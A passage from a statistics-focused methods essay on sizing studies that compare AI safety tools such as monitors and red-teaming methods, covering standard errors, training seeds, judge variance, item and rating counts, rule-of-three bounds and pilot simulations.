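Doubling the runs barely changes the standard error, while doubling the settings reduces it to 2.9. Detecting a lead of 5 points takes about 71 settings (2.80² × 225/25) if the researcher ignores run noise, and 73 if they include it. The last column uses the normal distribution, so it slightly understates the smallest detectable lead for small studies. With 14 settings, using the t distribution raises that lead to about 12 points.

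Variation between test items also adds little to the standard error when each setting has a reasonable number of items. If the lead varied by 40 points between items and each setting had 100 items, the standard error with 14 settings would rise only from 4.1 to 4.2.

The number of runs matters much more when each run yields a single success or failure, as in the earlier calculation for AuditBench. If both tools succeed half the time, the standard deviation across runs is 71 points instead of 10, and the standard error with 14 settings and 16 runs is 6.2 points. Doubling the runs lowers the standard error to 5.2 points, while doubling the settings instead lowers it to 4.4.

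Repetition helps even more in an example from Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, where the variance from random answers is three times the variance of the true differences between questions. With 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question from each model instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to about 7.5 points. Miller advises against lowering a model's sampling temperature to suppress this randomness, because that changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions.

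Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found much less benefit from repetition when they ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the intervals by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most, because models usually passed a problem every time or failed it every time. The result comes from one benchmark at a low temperature.

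New settings usually cost more than new runs, particularly if the researcher has to train a target model for each one. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the best number of runs on a fixed budget, which for two tools becomes

R = (σᵣ/σₛ) × √(cost of a new setting / cost of a run).

With standard deviations of 10 and 15 points, 16 runs per setting are optimal only if adding a setting takes as many resources as 576 runs. When each run is scored simply as a success or failure, 16 runs are optimal if adding a setting takes as many resources as about 12 runs. Sixteen investigations per target model can therefore be a sensible choice in a study like AuditBench, where each investigation either succeeds or fails.

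Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, propose repeating only some tasks and setting the width of the interval by how much the repeats disagree. Their intervals are narrower when repeats mostly agree.

In a comparison of multilingual models, the settings are languages. When *Beyond statistical significance* (2025) resampled the languages as well as the runs, many differences between models fell below two standard errors.

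### Training seeds and judges

Some errors affect every setting at once, so adding settings does not reduce them. If a researcher trains one copy of a monitor and tests it in every setting, a lucky training run raises its score in all of them. The variance formula then needs another term, σ²ₜ/T, where T is the number of copies of each tool and σₜ is the standard deviation of one tool's lead over another across pairs of copies. If σₜ is 3 points and T is 1, the standard error can't fall below 3 points.

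For a claim that one design is better than another, the number of training seeds per design is roughly

T = 15.7 × (s/δ)²,

where s is the standard deviation across seeds within a design and δ is the difference to detect. One autoencoder design mentioned earlier had a standard deviation of 0.009 across seeds on the RAVEL average. Detecting a difference of 0.01 between two such designs would take about 13 seeds each, or 14 with the t distribution. Three seeds are enough only for much larger differences.

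Using a single judge creates a similar problem. In the variance formula in *CyclicJudge* (2026), adding judges reduces judge bias, but adding scenarios does not. As with red-teaming methods, using the same judge for both tools cancels only the errors that affect them equally.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured these sources on 141 responses from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and their disagreements about particular items accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the judging prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would reduce the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Expanding that design to five prompts and eight repeats would cost 120 times as much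 as using one judge and one prompt, and would reduce the error by only another 5%.

Three judges are too few to estimate the variance between judges precisely, but the judge terms were still the largest when Messing left out any one judge. The result doesn't apply to tests with an answer key, such as MMLU, where variation between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and adding questions was therefore the better use of resources.

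### Test items for a reliable order

*How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) tested whether small subsets of a benchmark rank models in the same order as the full benchmark. It used up to 470 models and four ways of choosing informative items, and counted a difference between two models as detectable if the subset ordered them correctly at least 80% of the time.

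With ten items, no method of selecting items could reliably order models less than 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, or less than 6.5 points apart on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. With ten randomly chosen MMLU items, models had to be about 20 points apart to be ordered reliably. Separating models of similar quality often took about 250 items, and with that many, choosing items at random worked about as well as the special selection methods.

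The number of test items needed also depends on which models are compared. Among 32 models with 8 billion parameters, 51% of pairs differed by at most 5 points on MMLU-Pro, and no 25-item subset could reliably order pairs that close. Even with 1,000 items, most methods could not reliably order the 21% of pairs within 2 points of each other.

Ranking two tools correctly 80% of the time is a much weaker standard than 80% power in a significance test. It requires a true difference of only 0.84 standard errors, while the test requires 2.80. If items are chosen at random, the test therefore needs about 11 times as many, so 250 items becomes roughly 2,800. Miller's formula gives 969 questions for detecting a 3-point difference under fairly favourable assumptions.

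Human evaluations are often much smaller than this. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, found that the usual 50 to 100 summaries gave 80% power only when two summarization systems differed by more than 5 points on an automatic score. For differences of 1 to 2 points, power was about 20% with 100 summaries and 50% with 500.

### Ratings per item

When people label the outputs, the researcher has to choose between labelling more outputs and collecting more labels for each. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026) found that 5 to 10 ratings per item were often too few. They fitted a simulation to real ratings of toxic and offensive text, then used it to compare an ideal model with a deliberately perturbed one.

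The best balance between the number of items and the number of ratings per item depended on the metric. For the average absolute error, 1,000 items needed at least 25 ratings each, and as many as 100 worked best in some simulations. For the share of items on which one model was closer to the human average, more items with fewer ratings each worked better.

Homan and colleagues treated every rating as independent, although the same person usually rates many items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) modelled raters across items and found that the best number of raters rose from 9 to 20 on one dataset and from 40 to 100 on another.

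For ranking translation systems, by contrast, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that one rating for each of n documents gave more stable rankings than two ratings for each of n/2. This is probably because every new item makes an average score more precise, whereas absolute error is inflated by noise in each item's human average, which only more ratings of that item can reduce. Researchers measuring a tool's average success rate should usually label more outputs once each, but measuring how closely a tool matches the range of human opinion requires many labels per output.

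### Bounds after zero successes

Red-teaming tools sometimes find nothing, and monitors sometimes miss nothing. If an event has probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 in the rule of three is −ln 0.05, which is 2.996, rounded up. A monitor that catches all 14 hidden behaviours in a study could still miss up to 19% of similar behaviours, using the exact formula at 95% confidence. Testing several versions of each behaviour doesn't lower this bound much, because the versions are related.

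In July 2026, Kaur applied this calculation to safety benchmarks in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Zero harmful responses to 520 prompts gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the harm rate. A benchmark needs 299 prompts to have less than a 5% chance of passing a model whose true harm rate is 1%. For a true rate of 0.1%, it needs 2,995 prompts, more than any of the eight benchmarks Kaur compared.

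Comparing two low rates takes far more data than bounding one. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power requires about 3,679 prompts per model in a one-sided test and 4,670 in a two-sided test. A researcher comparing two red-teaming tools with success rates this low would need a similar number per tool if the tools ran on separate prompts.

Related prompts weaken the bound. If prompts come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 520 of them provide about as much information as 274 independent prompts, and the bound rises to roughly 1.1%. An expert who sends a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply, has completed one trial. Kaur also warns that a bound for test prompts does not apply to real use unless the test prompts resemble real requests.

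A tool's failure to find harm is informative only if the tool would probably have found any harm that was there. Kaur recommends measuring this with a positive control, a model known to have the harmful capability. Suppose a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of safe models, a failure would reduce the odds by only a third. A meta-evaluation that includes both model organisms and ordinary models can estimate both success rates.

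### When only five tools exist

A researcher can't test 35 monitors if only five exist. The simplest solution is to limit the claim to those five and spend the budget on more settings, which can still show that one monitor is better than another.

The researcher should report the difference between each pair of tools, with an interval based on settings, and then work out the ranks that the data allow:

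1. Test all the pairs, correcting for their number.
2. A tool's best plausible rank is one plus the number of tools that are significantly better.
3. Its worst plausible rank is the total number of tools minus the number that are significantly worse.

For the invented table of five tools and four settings, a t-test for each of the ten pairs with a Bonferroni correction requires a t of 7.45. Only B's leads over D and E exceed that, with t values of 9.2 and 11.0. So B could plausibly rank anywhere from 1 to 3, D and E from 2 to 5, and A and C from 1 to 5. A has the highest mean, but B's leads over the weaker tools vary less across settings.

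Wide intervals for rank are normal even in larger studies. Zhou and colleagues found that 95% intervals covered two to four positions for 15 of their 16 models.

The researcher can also test the benchmark on deliberately weakened versions of a tool. For example, replacing a share f of a monitor's verdicts with coin flips lowers its expected balanced accuracy from b to 0.5 + (1 − f)(b − 0.5). A monitor with a balanced accuracy of 0.90 would fall to 0.86, 0.80 and 0.70 for shares of 10%, 25% and 50%. If the benchmark consistently separates the original monitor from the 0.80 version but not from the 0.86 version, it can detect a 10-point loss of this kind but not a 4-point loss.

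These versions are not independent tools. Five monitors with three weakened versions of each make 20 rows but only five families, and the added spread in quality would inflate a correlation over all 20. The mistakes introduced by coin flips may also differ from those that separate real monitors. The researcher should report each set of versions separately and leave them out of the main correlation. Ordering the versions wrongly reveals a clear problem with a benchmark, but a benchmark that passes this check may still fail to compare different methods.

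### Simulating power from a pilot

The formulas above don't cover every design. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) estimates power for comparisons of language systems by simulation, and the same approach works for safety tools:

1. Run a pilot with at least two tools, several settings and two or three runs per setting. Estimate how much the lead varies between settings, runs and items.
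2. Choose the smallest lead that would matter to a user. The lead seen in the pilot is a poor choice, because it is noisy and may be the reason the researcher decided to continue.
3. Generate an artificial study with that true lead, the estimated variation and the planned numbers of settings, runs and items.
4. Apply the planned analysis, including clustering and any correction for multiple tests.
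5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at least 1,000 times. The share of significant results is the estimated power, accurate to about 2.5 points when power is near 80%.
6. Set the true lead to zero and repeat. If more than about 5% of the results are significant, the analysis gives too many false positives.

To plan a correlation study, the researcher simulates each tool's true scores on the benchmark and the criterion, using the assumed correlation between the two, and then adds noise to both. If some tools share a base model, their simulated true scores should also be correlated with each other.

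A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of the variation between settings. If 14 settings show a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is about 11 to 24 points, assuming normality. The number of settings needed to detect a 5-point lead could therefore range from 37 to 183. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends adding a margin for this uncertainty. A researcher can choose the margin by repeating the simulation with several plausible standard deviations.

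### Claims that each design permits

The table assumes independent tools and settings, and a lead that varies by 15 points between settings and 10 points between runs.

| Study design | Strongest claim |
|---|---|
| Five tools, one setting, many items | The order of these tools in this setting, where the intervals separate them |
| Two tools, 14 settings, 16 runs | One tool is better on average in similar settings, if its true lead is about 12 points or more |
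| Two tools, about 73 settings, 16 runs | The same, for a lead of about 5 points |
| One trained copy of each design | One copy is better than the other, but not necessarily one design |
| 10 or 11 tools and a criterion | The benchmark has some relation to the criterion, if the true correlation is about 0.8 |
| 35 or 72 tools and a criterion | The strength of a correlation near 0.8, with an interval 0.3 or 0.2 wide |
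| Weakened versions of one tool | The benchmark detects a known amount of this kind of damage to this tool |
| No successes in n independent trials | The success rate on similar trials is below about 3/n |
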